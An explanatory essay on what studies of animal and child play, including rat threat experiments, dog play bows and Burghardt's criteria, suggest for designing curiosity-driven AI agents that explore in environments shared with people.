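# What animal and child play suggests for curiosity-driven AI agents in shared environments

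## What counts as play, and what is a curiosity-driven agent?

Play is behaviour that animals and people start voluntarily and repeat with variations, although it brings no immediate practical result. Puppies wrestle, children build dens, and biologists have also described play in birds, reptiles, fish and octopuses. Play overlaps with exploration, which means gathering information about an object, a place or a partner.

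Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on a machine counterpart to play since the early 1990s. They build curiosity-driven agents, which are programs that try things out because they are rewarded for novelty or learning, whether or not they complete a task. Such an agent can do little damage inside a closed simulation, but in a home, on a street or on the open internet, its experiments affect people who are busy with something else. Young animals and children also try things out around others, and some features of their play seem to limit the harm.

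### Burghardt's five criteria

For a long time, observers identified play mostly by intuition, and they saw it more readily in animals that resemble us. *Play Behavior* (Pellis and Pellis) gives the example of young cockroaches, which spar without the usual outcomes of a fight. Biologists declined to call this play, though nearly everyone would if two kittens did it. Some researchers even classed the wrestling of young laboratory rats as immature aggression, until evidence from the brain showed that play and aggression engage different mechanisms.

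Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist at the University of Tennessee, had studied young reptiles for years without seeing anything he thought was play. He changed his mind at the National Zoo in Washington, where a softshell turtle named Pigface was batting a basketball around, as the university's news release *UT professor defines play, discovers even turtles need recess* (2010) recounts. In a 2005 book he proposed five criteria, which Miller (2017), in *Creating a common terminology for play behavior to increase cross-disciplinary research*, quotes in full. In plainer words they are:

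1. The behaviour is not fully functional where it occurs. Some of its movements, or the things it aims at, do nothing for survival at that moment. A cat that stalks and pounces on a ball of yarn gets no meal.
2. The behaviour is voluntary, or rewarding in itself. A dog drops a ball at its owner's feet for the tenth time with no treat on offer.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. The player may leave out the final step, exaggerate, fumble, or start at an earlier age than the serious behaviour needs. A child takes a huge, slow swing at a friend, falls over, and then lets the friend have a turn.
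4. The player repeats it, but not rigidly. A child goes down a slide feet first, then head first, then backwards. A caged bear that paces the same line with the same number of steps is not playing.
5. It begins when the animal is well fed, healthy and free from stress, and has nothing more urgent to do, such as mating or avoiding a predator. Burghardt calls this a "relaxed field". Children run about after lunch, while the one with a fever sits out.

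To count as play, a behaviour has to meet all five criteria, each in at least one respect (Burghardt, 2011, *Defining and Recognizing Play*). Pellis and Pellis add that it can meet them barely or by a wide margin. One criterion alone would include too much. *Play fighting revisited* (2024), a review of play in many species, notes that infant mice groom their faces incompletely and chicks go through unfinished versions of dust bathing. Nobody considers these behaviours play.

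An experiment with bumblebees illustrates these criteria. In *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022), 45 tagged bees had a clear path from their nest to sugar water and pollen for three hours a day over 18 days. Wooden balls lay on both sides of the path, loose on one side and stuck down on the other. The bees left the path, climbed onto the loose balls and rolled them, 910 times in all. They never tried to feed from a ball, so the rolling served no visible purpose. In a separate experiment, bees that had rolled balls in a chamber of one colour later preferred that colour, which suggests they found the rolling rewarding. The movement differed from how bees handle flowers, mate or sting, and the rolls varied in length and duration.

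For the low-stress criterion, the researchers arranged a relaxed setting instead of testing whether the bees needed one. They supplied constant food, avoided handling the bees during the experiment and kept them with their colony. They also could not rule out that the bees rolled balls because the laboratory offered too little else to do.

Biologists usually sort animal play into three kinds. Locomotor play is running, leaping and twisting with no need to get anywhere, as when piglets scamper and hop on the spot. In object play, an animal manipulates something lifeless, such as a cat pawing and biting a toy. Social play involves a partner, and its best-studied form is play fighting, in which animals wrestle and chase without injuring each other or winning any resource. An animal can combine these kinds, but Pellis and Pellis report that individuals that do more of one kind are not more likely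 to do more of the others, so a finding about wrestling rats may not hold for an otter playing with a stone.

### Exploration and play

A child with a new toy may explore it and play with it within the same few minutes. In the 1960s, the psychologist Corinne Hutt distinguished exploration from play by watching what children did with an unfamiliar object. *Back to Actual Behavior*, a paper on exploration in autistic children, describes the purpose-built box she used, which had a lever that set off a buzzer or a chime. Children who are exploring an object are hard to distract, and they have a raised heart rate and a flat or even unhappy expression. When they play with it, their heart rate is lower, they look cheerful, and they are easily distracted.

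St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025), in *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, describe the shift from exploration to play as a change of question, from "What can this object do?" to "What can I do with this object?" For example, a child who presses a lever to find out what happens is exploring, but once the child knows that it rings a chime, pressing it to ring the chime for a teddy bear's dinner is play.

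Exploration also fades quickly once an object is familiar, whereas play increases before it declines. Galpayage Dona and colleagues used this difference to argue that their bees were not simply checking the balls for food, since the rolling increased over several days before it declined. Exploration comes before play in child development too. Babies of eight or nine months mostly explore their toys, and pretend play with objects starts at around a year.

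Researchers draw the line between play and exploration in different places. St John Wallis and colleagues mention a recent theory that play evolved as a by-product of curiosity-driven exploration. If that is right, the two share an origin, but the distinction still matters for machines because most of what engineers call artificial curiosity is a way of seeking information, which makes it exploration. Exploration does not need a relaxed field. An animal may inspect a strange object because it is uneasy, with its muscles ready to run. A machine that explores therefore does not automatically get the protective features of play, and designers who want those features have to add them.

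### Do animals play only when they are safe?

The claim that animals play only when they are safe is partly true by definition. An observer who doesn't count anything a hungry or frightened animal does as play will never record such an animal playing.

Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020), in *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, studied 50 captive otters of two species, many of which pass stones rapidly between their forepaws and sometimes their mouths. The researchers identified juggling by these movements, whatever state the otter was in, and saw more of it when the otters were hungry. The hungry otters are an exception to the rule that animals play when they are safe only if Burghardt's low-stress criterion is applied loosely, because under a strict reading they were not playing. Allison and colleagues suggest that the juggling may be a misdirected behaviour in hungry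 otters, which is a reasonable guess, but it has to be argued from the behaviour itself and not from the definition of play.

Evidence on the question has to identify play by signs other than calm. One method is to count particular movements. *Animal play and animal welfare* (Held and Špinka, 2011) describes several exactly. A scamper is two or more forward hops in rapid succession, and in a "pin" one rat lies on its back with another standing over it. The movements have to be chosen carefully, because rats also pin each other in real fights, and researchers use pinning to measure those fights too. *Play fighting revisited* gives a better sign. Playing rats compete to nuzzle the nape of the partner's neck, while fighting rats try to bite the lower back, flanks or face. An observer can record that difference without knowing whether the rat is hungry or has just smelled a cat. *Nuancing ‘Emotional’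 Social Play*, a review of social play, also identifies play by its form, including whether the partners swap roles and whether the stronger one holds back.

When tested with measures like these, the rule sometimes fails. Held and Špinka think there is strong evidence that hardship reduces play, but they also report "dissident cases", such as kittens that played more when their mothers gave them less milk and care. Pellis and Pellis note that severe stress may dampen play while mild or moderate stress may encourage it.

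Specialists also disagree about whether calm belongs in the definition. Miller collected definitions from 16 experts, about half of whom studied people. Six definitions included good health and welfare, and all six came from researchers who study other animals. The psychologist Angeline Lillard has questioned the low-stress criterion for human play. St John Wallis and colleagues write that animals "most commonly" play in a relaxed setting, which makes calm a tendency that researchers can measure rather than a requirement. Requiring calm does exclude the pacing and rocking of distressed zoo animals, but a definition that requires it cannot be used as evidence that safety causes play.

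### Agents, rewards and shared environments

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. A robot vacuum cleaner runs a simple one. Many recent agents use a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and can operate a computer by writing commands.

Engineers train many agents with a reward, a number computed after the agent acts. Training makes actions followed by high numbers more frequent. The vacuum cleaner's reward might be the amount of dust it picks up. This kind of reward is a training signal and does not imply that the agent enjoys anything. Biologists use the word differently, and call play rewarding because animals will work for it. Held and Špinka describe young chimpanzees for whom the chance to play was as strong an incentive as fresh fruit.

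Designers usually tie an agent's reward to a task, but an intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning or surprise. Suppose a robot arm predicts what its camera will show after each movement. It predicts that a cup will slide when nudged, but the cup tips over. The large gap between prediction and result produces a large reward, and training pushes the robot towards more actions of that sort. Another version rewards learning progress, meaning how quickly the predictions improve. Neither reward depends on whose cup it is. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is this machine playing?* that the agent still has some outside direction, because people chose what to compute.

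An agent built on a language model can be told more directly to be curious. Cloos and colleagues at MIT connected a coding assistant to a body on a simulated island and gave it a text file describing it as curious and easily bored. They set no task and computed no reward while it ran. A curiosity-driven agent is therefore one whose choice of what to do depends at least partly on an intrinsic reward or on an instruction to be curious.

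Cloos and colleagues argue that their agents' behaviour shows four signatures of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. A low-stress setting is not among the four, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a program that cannot go hungry. The agents' environment provided something similar, though. Each agent had its own island in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, and the world returned to its starting state every hour. When one agent threw a ring into the sea, the ring was lost only until the next reset.

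A shared environment, by contrast, is any place, physical or digital, where the agent's actions affect people, animals or other agents who have their own purposes there. Examples include a kitchen, a company's file store and a public website. The people affected may be bystanders who never agreed to take part in the agent's exploration, and no hourly reset restores what they lose. Cloos and colleagues conclude that a car on the road or a robot in a factory should not improvise, and that agents need playgrounds built for safe exploration. But an agent that works among people will keep meeting things it does not know, and some of what it needs to learn may exist only in that environment.

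Animals and children routinely learn in shared environments, so their play is worth studying for the design of curiosity-driven agents. But play does not necessarily protect everyone involved. Burghardt's relaxed field concerns the player's safety, and none of his five criteria mentions anyone else. Which features of play limit the risks of exploration for the explorer and those nearby, and can engineers build them into a machine?

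## When do animals play, and what makes them stop?

Researchers can separately test two of the conditions in Burghardt's relaxed field: enough food and freedom from threat. Hunger and threat both stop play, but a hungry rat plays again straight after a meal, while a rat that has smelled a cat may not play in the same place for a week.

### Energy to spare

Play uses energy without supplying any. According to Burghardt's surplus resource theory, animals play when they have more energy than they need to survive and grow. Young mammals have this surplus because their mothers' milk feeds them reliably and they don't have to find food themselves (Mallpress and Špinka, *The practicality of practice*, 2023).

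If the theory is right, play should fall when food runs short, and in many species it does. *Play and Adversity* (Siviy, 2010) describes squirrel monkeys that played far less once experimenters made their food harder to get. It also cites a study of 111 Kenyan schoolchildren, in which the better-fed children were more active in the playground. The monkeys had less spare time as well as fewer calories, so that result doesn't separate the effects of the two. Time may matter by itself. In *Compete to Play*, a study of long-tailed macaques, solitary object play increased with idle time and showed no relation to how much the monkeys foraged.

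An experiment with rats is easier to interpret. Siviy and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp kept young rats without food for 24 hours, and play virtually disappeared. They then let the rats eat for 20 minutes, and the rats immediately played as much as they had before the fast. One short meal is unlikely to have replaced a day's lost energy, so the rats had probably stopped playing because they felt hungry, not because they lacked the energy. *Negative play contagion in calves* (Größbacher, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) cites a field experiment in which wild meerkats that received extra food played for twice as long over the next hour.

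A longer shortage often reduces play without ending it. When researchers cut the milk of white-tailed deer fawns by a third, the fawns played less and grazed much more, but did not stop playing. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* compares wild orangutans at two sites. At Tuanan, young orangutans played with others up to a few minutes more a day when fruit was plentiful. At Suaq, the fruit supply made no difference. Social play never stopped completely, even during long periods with very little fruit. Animals would probably not keep playing through such periods if play were only a way to use up a surplus.

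### What play costs, and what it may be for

Play can use little energy. Größbacher and colleagues cite estimates of 2% of energy intake for pronghorn fawns and 0.9% for white-tailed deer. Some other effects of play are more harmful. *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, Llamazares-Martín and Palagi's review of play in sea lions, fur seals and walruses, also covers land mammals. Running and leaping in play slows the growth of young Assamese macaques, especially males, which play more than females. Cheetah cubs often get mild injuries in play fights, which can impair them for a while.

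Play can also be deadly. The biologist Robert Harcourt recorded 102 attacks by South American sea lions on young fur seals. Of these, 26 ended in a kill, and about 22 of those kills (85%) happened while the pups were playing in tidal pools. We can't tell from these figures how much play raised the danger without knowing how much of their time the pups spent playing in the pools. But play would plausibly raise it because, as Llamazares-Martín and Palagi argue, pups at play watch their playmates instead of watching for sea lions.

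Biologists have long looked for a benefit that would outweigh such drawbacks. The oldest proposal, made by Karl Groos in the 1890s, is that young animals play to practise serious behaviour. The direct evidence for this is weak. T. M. Caro found that kittens raised with and without toys became equally successful hunters, and Lynda Sharpe found that meerkats that had played more when young were no better at hunting or defending territory. Other studies support the practice hypothesis, and Mallpress and Špinka point out that small, delayed benefits are difficult to detect in the wild. According to Siviy, rats that grow up alone tend to become more anxious adults, but isolation deprives them of all company, not only play.

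*Mammalian play* (Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff, 2001) proposed a broader kind of practice, "training for the unexpected", in which animals use play to rehearse a sudden loss of control, such as slipping or being knocked over. An animal with this experience should recover its balance more easily, and cope better emotionally, when something goes wrong outside play. To get the training, it has to put itself at a disadvantage on purpose, for instance by moving less carefully than it could, which the paper calls self-handicapping. Siberian ibex kids seem to do something similar when they choose to play on slopes instead of flat ground. If the hypothesis is right, some risk is useful to the player, so we would not expect animals to wait for perfectly safe conditions.

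Mallpress and Špinka asked when play would be worthwhile if it were practice, but worse practice than the real activity. They modelled a young mammal that has some free time at each of 200 steps and can use it to forage, play or rest. A parent supplies extra food for the first 50 steps. The animal's situation consists of its energy reserves (x), its skill (a) and the time (t). If it reaches the end with at least 150 units of energy, it can breed and scores 1, and otherwise it scores 0. The researchers worked backwards from the last step to find the expected score for each activity in each situation. The best choice is the activity with the highest expected score:

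U*(x, a, t) = max(U_forage, U_play, U_rest)

These are their main default settings, per step:

| Activity | Energy cost | Energy gained | Chance of improving skill | Risk of being killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 2 | 5, with probability 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Play | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

In the model, play is safer than foraging but worse in every other respect. In one version, skill helps the animal escape predators. An unskilled forager at first has a 1 in 200 chance of being killed at each step, compared with 1 in 5,000 for an animal that is playing. The best strategy is to spend all free time playing until the parent stops supplying food, and then to forage much more. In a version meant to resemble cats, skill makes hunting more successful, and play is worthwhile almost only while the parent still supplies food. When play is the only way to learn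 the social skills needed for breeding, the animals play until they mature.

These results depend on Mallpress and Špinka's assumption that play is safer than foraging. In the version about escaping predators, play takes up at least 5% of free time only if unskilled foraging is about six times as deadly as play. The assumption is reasonable for an animal that can choose a safe time and place to play, with an adult nearby. It is less reasonable for Harcourt's fur seals, and Mallpress and Špinka cite his work as evidence that playing animals can be dangerously inattentive. The model therefore describes when safe practice would benefit an animal, but it is not evidence that play is safe.

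Play might also have spread without any benefit. Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt (2015), in *To play or not to play?*, simulated animals that could forage or rest, then introduced a mutation that made some of them play. Playing used energy, carried a higher risk of death than resting and did not benefit the player. The mutation still spread through the whole population, although the animals spent little time playing. According to *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play*, this could have happened because players used up more of the food, and when food was limited, animals that did not play survived less well. When play improved foraging in the simulation, it evolved quickly, but the population of players eventually collapsed. Real animals are far more complicated, but the simulation is a reason not to infer that play is beneficial just because it uses energy and carries risk.

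### Light, cat fur and a hiding place

Researchers can find out what stops play without settling what it is for. Siviy's work on rats is the most systematic study of what stops it. He watches pairs of young rats and counts pins and nape contacts (one rat touching the back of the other's neck with its snout or front paws), so he does not have to judge whether the rats look relaxed.

The simplest threat was bright light. Rats are mostly active at night and play less in bright light. Siviy and a colleague placed pairs of rats in a dark chamber for a five-minute test. After 100 seconds they switched on a bright light, and play dropped immediately. After another 100 seconds they switched it off, and the rats resumed playing almost at once.

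Cat smell had a much longer effect. When Panksepp placed a small tuft of cat fur in the test chamber, the rats stopped playing. Although he then cleaned the chamber thoroughly, they did not play there for three to five days. Rats fear cat smell without having to learn to. In an earlier study, Panksepp and a colleague had cut the nerve from the vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals from other animals. Cat smell no longer suppressed play in those rats, so the smell was responsible rather than the sight of an unfamiliar object.

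Siviy repeated the experiment in Iain McGregor's laboratory at the University of Sydney, using pieces of a fabric collar that a cat had worn and pieces of an unworn one. The rats stopped playing when a piece of the worn collar was in the chamber, and they did not play there for up to seven days afterwards.

The delay puzzled Siviy because hungry rats had played again as soon as they had eaten. He suspected that the bare chamber caused it, since a rat that detects a cat will run if it can, hide if there is cover, and freeze if it can do neither. He added a small box for the rats to hide in. Such a refuge is a safety cue, a sign to the animal that danger is low. But the rats still stopped playing near the worn collar, and they still did not play for seven days.

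The hide box did affect where the rats played. Siviy had expected them to use the larger main chamber, where they had room to chase each other, but about 75% of the pins took place in the box. Later studies gave a similar figure. Siviy suggests that rats may reduce the risk from predators by choosing where to play. A cramped box may also simply make it easier for one rat to pin another.

The location of the threat mattered more. When rats smelled the cat in one setting and met their playmate in a different one, they started playing again much sooner. This suggests that the rats went a week without playing mainly because they had learned to fear the chamber.

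Rats that had smelled the cat elsewhere remained cautious even after they were playing as much as before. A wary rat stays inside the hide box and pushes its snout out just far enough to scan the chamber. Siviy measured how long at least one of the rats spent in this head-out posture, and these rats still did a lot of scanning. Their continued caution is evidence against the strict view that animals play only when they are completely at ease.

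Early experience changed how quickly the rats recovered. In a procedure called handling, experimenters take newborn rats away from their mother each day for the first two weeks, typically for about 15 minutes. The mother licks and grooms them more when they return, and they grow up less fearful. Siviy and Kelly Harrison found that handled rats played more than other rats, but cat smell reduced play just as much in handled rats as in unhandled ones. The next day, in the same chamber, the unhandled rats still played less than usual, while the handled rats were back to normal. Both groups scanned for danger equally.

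The anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide (Librium) had a similar effect. It did not keep rats playing while the smell was present. But when Siviy and his colleagues exposed rats to the smell in one place and tested them in another, the treated rats returned to normal play sooner than untreated rats and also scanned more. Handling and the drug both shortened the period without play after the threat, but neither weakened the immediate response to it or made the rats less watchful.

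These experiments used laboratory rats in small chambers, and wild rats may respond differently to a predator's smell. *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food* tested nine predator odours on a colony living in a barn. The rats collected food as readily near the odours as elsewhere, probably because they knew the place and had burrows and other shelter nearby. The study measured feeding, not play, and a rat may eat at a level of risk that would stop it from playing. Still, cat smell probably stops play more in some settings than in others.

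### What happens in the brain

Rats still play after surgeons remove almost all of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain, so the basic control of play must lie deeper. One candidate is the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain involved in attack, escape and vocal calls. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) recorded from 85 cells in this region in five young rats while an experimenter tickled the rats or let them chase a hand.

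Tickling and chasing feel different to a rat and require different movements, so a cell that responds strongly to both is more likely to reflect playfulness than a particular touch or action. Gloveli and colleagues found most of these cells in the lateral columns, strips of tissue along the sides of the region. They then tickled three of the rats on a raised platform under strong light, which makes rats anxious. The rats made far fewer of the high-pitched calls that usually accompany play. The median firing rate of the 15 cells that had responded most strongly to play and tickling fell from 11.1 to 9.16 spikes per second. Since anxiety usually makes rats more aroused, the fall suggests that the cells' firing does not simply reflect arousal.

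The researchers also used light to switch off cells in the lateral columns, and the rats spent less time playing with each other. This is good evidence that play depends on the region. The link with threat is less certain, because the drop in firing was modest and the researchers measured it while a person tickled the rats, not while the rats played together. They also did not follow the cells over several days, so the recordings may help explain why play stops quickly but not why it takes so long to return.

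### The effect of companions

A companion can make a threat easier to cope with. Siviy exposed young rats to cat smell one at a time and returned them to the chamber the next day, either alone or with a partner that had not been exposed to the smell. Those with a partner hid less and moved around more. Bowen, Kevin and colleagues (2013), in *Defensive Aggregation (Huddling) in Rattus Norvegicus toward Predator Odor*, found that adult rats were more likely to approach a ball of cat fur when in a group of four than when alone. Over seven days of tests, some rats consistently investigated the fur while others mostly huddled. Neither experiment shows that company restores play, because Bowen and colleagues did not measure play and Siviy reports only hiding and activity.

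Companions can also reduce play. Größbacher and colleagues kept dairy calves in groups of three and gave each calf either a high milk allowance, which rose to 12 litres a day, or a low one of 6 litres. In some groups all three calves had the same allowance, and in others two had the high allowance and one had the low. Motion sensors on the calves' legs recorded running, turning and bucking for 18 hours a day.

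Well-fed calves played less when they had an underfed companion, although the researchers had expected them to draw the hungrier calf into play. In groups where every calf was well fed, calves played for an average of 15.2 minutes per 18 hours. Well-fed calves in mixed groups played for 12.3 minutes, which was not significantly more than the 11.4 minutes in groups where every calf was underfed. Underfed calves in mixed groups played for 10.9 minutes, so having well-fed companions did not increase their play. The sensors overestimated total play but were reliable for comparing calves.

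Well-fed calves played by themselves for 9.6 minutes in mixed groups, compared with 11.6 minutes in groups without an underfed calf. Their play in pairs did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group. Having one fewer energetic partner therefore probably doesn't explain why they played less, because it should have reduced play in pairs the most. Größbacher and colleagues think the hungry calf was in a worse emotional state, which spread to the others, and they call this negative play contagion. Their study showed that having an underfed companion reduced play, but it did not measure the calves' emotions, and they ask for further research to confirm the contagion.

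### Stopping fast and returning slowly

The threat experiments suggest that play stops quickly when an animal detects danger, returns slowly in the place where the danger appeared, and can continue alongside vigilance once it has returned.

Play seems to return slowly only after certain threats. Rats played again almost immediately after a bright light was switched off or a meal ended their hunger. A rat can detect directly that a light is off or that its stomach is full, but it has more trouble establishing that a cat is gone, because a cat that has left its smell in a place may come back.

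Relaxing too early is also a worse mistake for a rat than staying cautious too long, because it may lose its life rather than just some time for play. Lost playtime still matters. Rats play most intensely between about 28 and 35 days of age, so a rat that didn't play for a week could miss that whole period. If it fears only one place, it loses less playtime because it can play elsewhere. Engineers who want a machine's exploration to depend on risk face a similar choice about how long and how widely a warning should apply.

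Studies from more than one laboratory, using several kinds of threat, have found that play stops quickly. The evidence that play returns slowly and that animals stay vigilant is narrower, since it comes mostly from pairs of young laboratory rats exposed to cat smell. It is not yet clear whether other species follow the same pattern, and some seem to play more when conditions are worse.

### Animals that play in bad conditions

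Slow lorises are small nocturnal primates with a venomous bite. In *Risky Business*, Barrett, Campera and colleagues (2021) recorded 663 play events among wild Javan slow lorises between 2012 and 2020. They identified play by its form, as mock fighting with gentle biting and no aggressive calls. The lorises played more when it rained and when the moon was bright, even though wet branches are slippery and moonlight makes lorises easier for predators to see.

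Barrett and colleagues see this as support for the idea that play is training for the unexpected. They also found that about two thirds of young lorises' play partners were adults, who are stronger and more experienced and so can make play more challenging. But the weather and the moon could affect play for other reasons. Lorises may be more active in humid conditions because there are more insects to eat. In bright moonlight they tend to travel less, which could keep family members close together and give them more chances to play.

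Rain and moonlight are also only rough measures of danger. The researchers noted three falls during play, and only four of the 55 captures of young lorises involved an animal with wounds. They did not test how the lorises responded to a predator. The study is a good reason to doubt that animals always choose the safest time to play, but it doesn't contradict the finding that rats stop playing when they smell a cat. Those rats also kept scanning for danger while they played.

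Kittens play more when they get less milk, which challenges surplus resource theory more directly. *Evidence for litter differences in play behaviour in pre-weaned pigs* lists deer, sheep, meerkats and primates as animals that play less when food is short, but it gives cats as an exception, citing an experiment in which researchers interrupted milk production with the drug bromocriptine. If play is practice for hunting, kittens that are losing their milk supply may have a reason to practise sooner. Caro's finding that toys made no difference to later hunting success makes this explanation less convincing, although he tested only one kind of play.

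Play may help children cope with stress. Siviy describes a study of preschool children who were upset on their first day. Those who had a chance to play became less anxious than those who listened to a story, and the effect was clearest in children who played alone. In another, children about to have surgery saw the equipment and then acted out the operation with a doll. They were less anxious than children who had not done so. The children in both studies were under stress when they began to play, so a strict low-stress criterion for play would exclude some of the play that seems to help them most.

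Stress can still change how children play. Children with leukaemia played less overall than children of the same age at a day-care centre. As their anxiety rose, they played alone more often and their play became more repetitive. Playing alone may help a sick child deal with fear, but as play becomes more repetitive, it gets closer to the rigid behaviour that Burghardt's fourth criterion excludes.

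## How do players show that they are only playing?

In a play fight, one animal chases, grabs and bites another, which ought to frighten it. If the second animal took this for a real attack, it would run away or fight back. Young rats stop playing when they smell a cat, but they let other rats pounce on them again and again. Either the movements of play differ enough from those of fighting for the rats to tell them apart, or the players add play signals, which are movements, facial expressions or sounds that mark the actions around them as play.

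### A nip that stands for a bite

In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972) describes visiting the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco in January 1952 to look for evidence that animals recognise signals as signals, which a sender can fake and a receiver can doubt. He saw two young monkeys playing, with movements that resembled combat. He could see that they were not fighting, and the monkeys evidently knew it too, so he concluded that they must be exchanging the message "this is play".

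Bateson explained the message with the example of a nip. In a fight, a bite means that the biter is attacking. A playful nip stands for a bite but does not mean an attack, much as the word "cat" stands for an animal with claws but cannot scratch. A threat such as a clenched fist stands for a punch that may follow, whereas the bite that a playful nip stands for is fictional.

Metacommunication is communication about how to interpret other messages. By exchanging the message "this is play", the monkeys set up a play frame, a shared understanding that their actions do not have their usual meaning or consequences. Bateson compared it to a picture frame, which viewers take as a sign not to interpret the picture as they would the wallpaper around it. He also thought the message was paradoxical, like "This sentence is false", because it uses "stands for" in two senses at once. He knew that logicians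 would object, but he saw no reason to expect mammals to think as logicians do.

Play frames can break down. Bateson notes that in the Andaman Islands, two sides made peace by letting each other strike ceremonial blows, but the ceremony turned into a battle if someone mistook these for real blows. Sometimes people create this uncertainty deliberately, as when they haze new members of a group and keep them wondering whether it is play.

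Bateson inferred that the monkeys were signalling because they were playing, but he did not identify a particular signal. His inference may be wrong, because the movements of play may be distinctive enough by themselves. For instance, a rat could tell a playful attack from a real one by where its partner aims. To show that a separate signal matters, researchers have to find one and work out what it does.

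### The dispute over play bows

The best-studied candidate for a play signal is the play bow, in which a dog crouches on its forelegs with its hindquarters up, often wagging its tail or barking. In *Social Communication in Canids*, the biologist Marc Bekoff found that the bow varies little in form or duration among adult dogs and young coyotes, wolves and beagles, which should make it easy to recognise. Dogs often bow to invite another dog to play, but they also bow in the middle of play.

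Bekoff (1995), in *Play Signals as Punctuation*, asked whether these later bows clarify what the bower is doing. He concentrated on the bite-shake, in which an animal bites its partner's head, neck or body and shakes its own head rapidly from side to side. Canids also do this when fighting or killing prey, so a partner could easily misread it. If bows mean something like "I still want to play", they should cluster around bite-shakes.

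He analysed films and notes of ten adult dogs and of four beagle, four wolf and four coyote pups aged three to seven weeks. The pups met the same littermate for 15 minutes a day in a small arena, an hour after feeding. Bekoff coded 35 actions and checked what the bower did immediately before and after each bow. Most bows came next to a bite-shake:

| Share of all bows | Dogs | Wolves | Coyotes |
|---|---|---|---|
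| Just before a bite-shake | 43% | 38% | 48% |
| Just after a bite-shake | 31% | 41% | 44% |
| Just before or after an ordinary bite, gentle mouthing or standing over the partner | 14.8% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

This pattern could have arisen because bite-shakes were common, so Bekoff also calculated what proportion of each kind of action had a bow next to it. The proportion was significantly higher for bite-shakes than for the other three kinds.

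The differences between species support his interpretation. Coyote pups are much more aggressive than dog or wolf pups and usually play only after fighting over rank, so a coyote has more reason to make its intentions clear. Coyotes bowed before or after a larger share of their bite-shakes than dogs or wolves did. They also bowed more often after standing over a partner, a posture that usually asserts dominance in coyote pups but not in beagles or wolves of the same age. In an earlier study, one dominant coyote pup tried 40 times to get her brother to chase her. She succeeded once, and that was the only time she had bowed first.

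But the evidence came from only four pups of each wild species, and Bekoff pooled repeated observations of the same animals, which makes the statistical results look stronger than they are. He also combined data from puppies and adult dogs.

Byosiere and Espinosa (2016), in *Investigating the function of play bows in adult pet dogs*, reached a different conclusion. With their colleague Barbara Smuts, they analysed 414 bows by 16 pet dogs in videos filmed over ten years. They recorded what both dogs did just before and just after each bow, and compared several explanations:

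- If bows clarify rough behaviour, the bower should attack more than its partner does before or after the bow. It did not. The researchers saw no bite-shakes next to bows at all, and ordinary bites and nips made up only 6% of the recorded behaviour.
- If a bow is a good position for launching an attack, as Pellis and Pellis had suggested, the bower should attack more after bowing. Instead, its partner did.
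- If a bow is a good position for escape, the bower should run away more afterwards. It did, but there had been little to escape from, and its partner often gave chase.
- If bows restart play, both dogs should be still more often before the bow than after it. This was the case.

Bite-shakes also become rarer as dogs grow up. Byosiere and Espinosa cite a study of litters in which bite-shakes made up 13% of attacking and self-handicapping behaviour at three to eight weeks, 4% at 10 to 23 weeks, and none at 27 to 40 weeks. Bekoff's result may therefore apply mainly to very young dogs. The newer sample is limited too, because one dog performed 45% of the bows.

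A follow-up with older puppies did not settle the matter. Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies*, compared 136 bows by dogs aged two to five months with 69 by wolves aged about three to eight months, all raised by people in the same way. The dogs' bows again tended to follow a pause and lead to more active play. The wolves' bows did not, and their partners were no more active after a bow than before it. Wolves that bowed bit more than their partners did, and more often before the bow than after it (13 bites against 7). The researchers therefore answered "maybe" on whether wolves' bows clarify intent, though the wolves that bowed may just have been the livelier players.

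Bekoff's claim holds up best for very young canids, especially coyotes, that still give each other rough, shaking bites. For dogs two months and older, the evidence favours the view that bows restart play. The two functions are compatible, because a dog that bows after a pause is also showing that it still wants to play. The tests on older animals compared average behaviour around all bows, so they might also have missed clarifying bows if these were rare. A more direct test would compare what happens after rough bites with and without a bow. Bekoff mentions unpublished data in which bows around risky actions were followed by play more often than by fighting, but without data on bites that had no bow, we can't tell how much the bow contributed.

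### Bowing to people

Play between dogs and people is a useful test of these explanations because the partner belongs to another species and rarely bites. *Play bows by dogs in dog-human play* (2025) examined 50 play sessions in which 27 dogs and 26 people played with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Ten of the dogs bowed, for a total of 50 bows. All ten bowed to their owners, and six also bowed to a stranger.

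The bows rarely came before or after a pause, or before the dog ran off. Most came while the dog was keeping an object away from the person or playing tug of war, or when the person was teasing it, for instance by keeping the object or pretending to throw it. Restarting play therefore does not explain bows in general. The study concludes that bows have several purposes and show that a dog wants to play. Seventeen of the dogs never bowed, so dogs can play with a person without bowing.

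*The evolutionary case for a little roughhousing* (Dingfelder, 2025) reports that the biologist Heather Brooks studied more than 200 bouts of play between different species, including a crocodile wrestling gently with an otter. She saw the play face, a loose, open-mouthed expression, in many videos of primates. Lions, magpies and a bird called the Arabian babbler also bow. This suggests that some signals work between species, but Brooks found most of her examples online, where people are more likely to post friendly encounters than ones that ended with a bite.

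### Holding back and taking turns

Players can also show that they are playing by how they fight. A rat with the advantage in a play fight often gives it up by rolling onto its back or defending itself half-heartedly. Magpies peck at each other's heads without full force and take turns winning. Young elk lock horns but do not butt heads, a move they keep for serious fights.

Self-handicapping, described in the last section as a way for an animal to practise losing control, may also reassure its partner. A strong player that lets a weaker one win gives up the advantage it would need in a real fight. Role reversal, in which the attacker becomes the defender, gives both players repeated evidence that neither is trying to win outright. Bekoff suggests that the varied order of actions in play may itself work as a signal, so a player need not keep adding separate signals.

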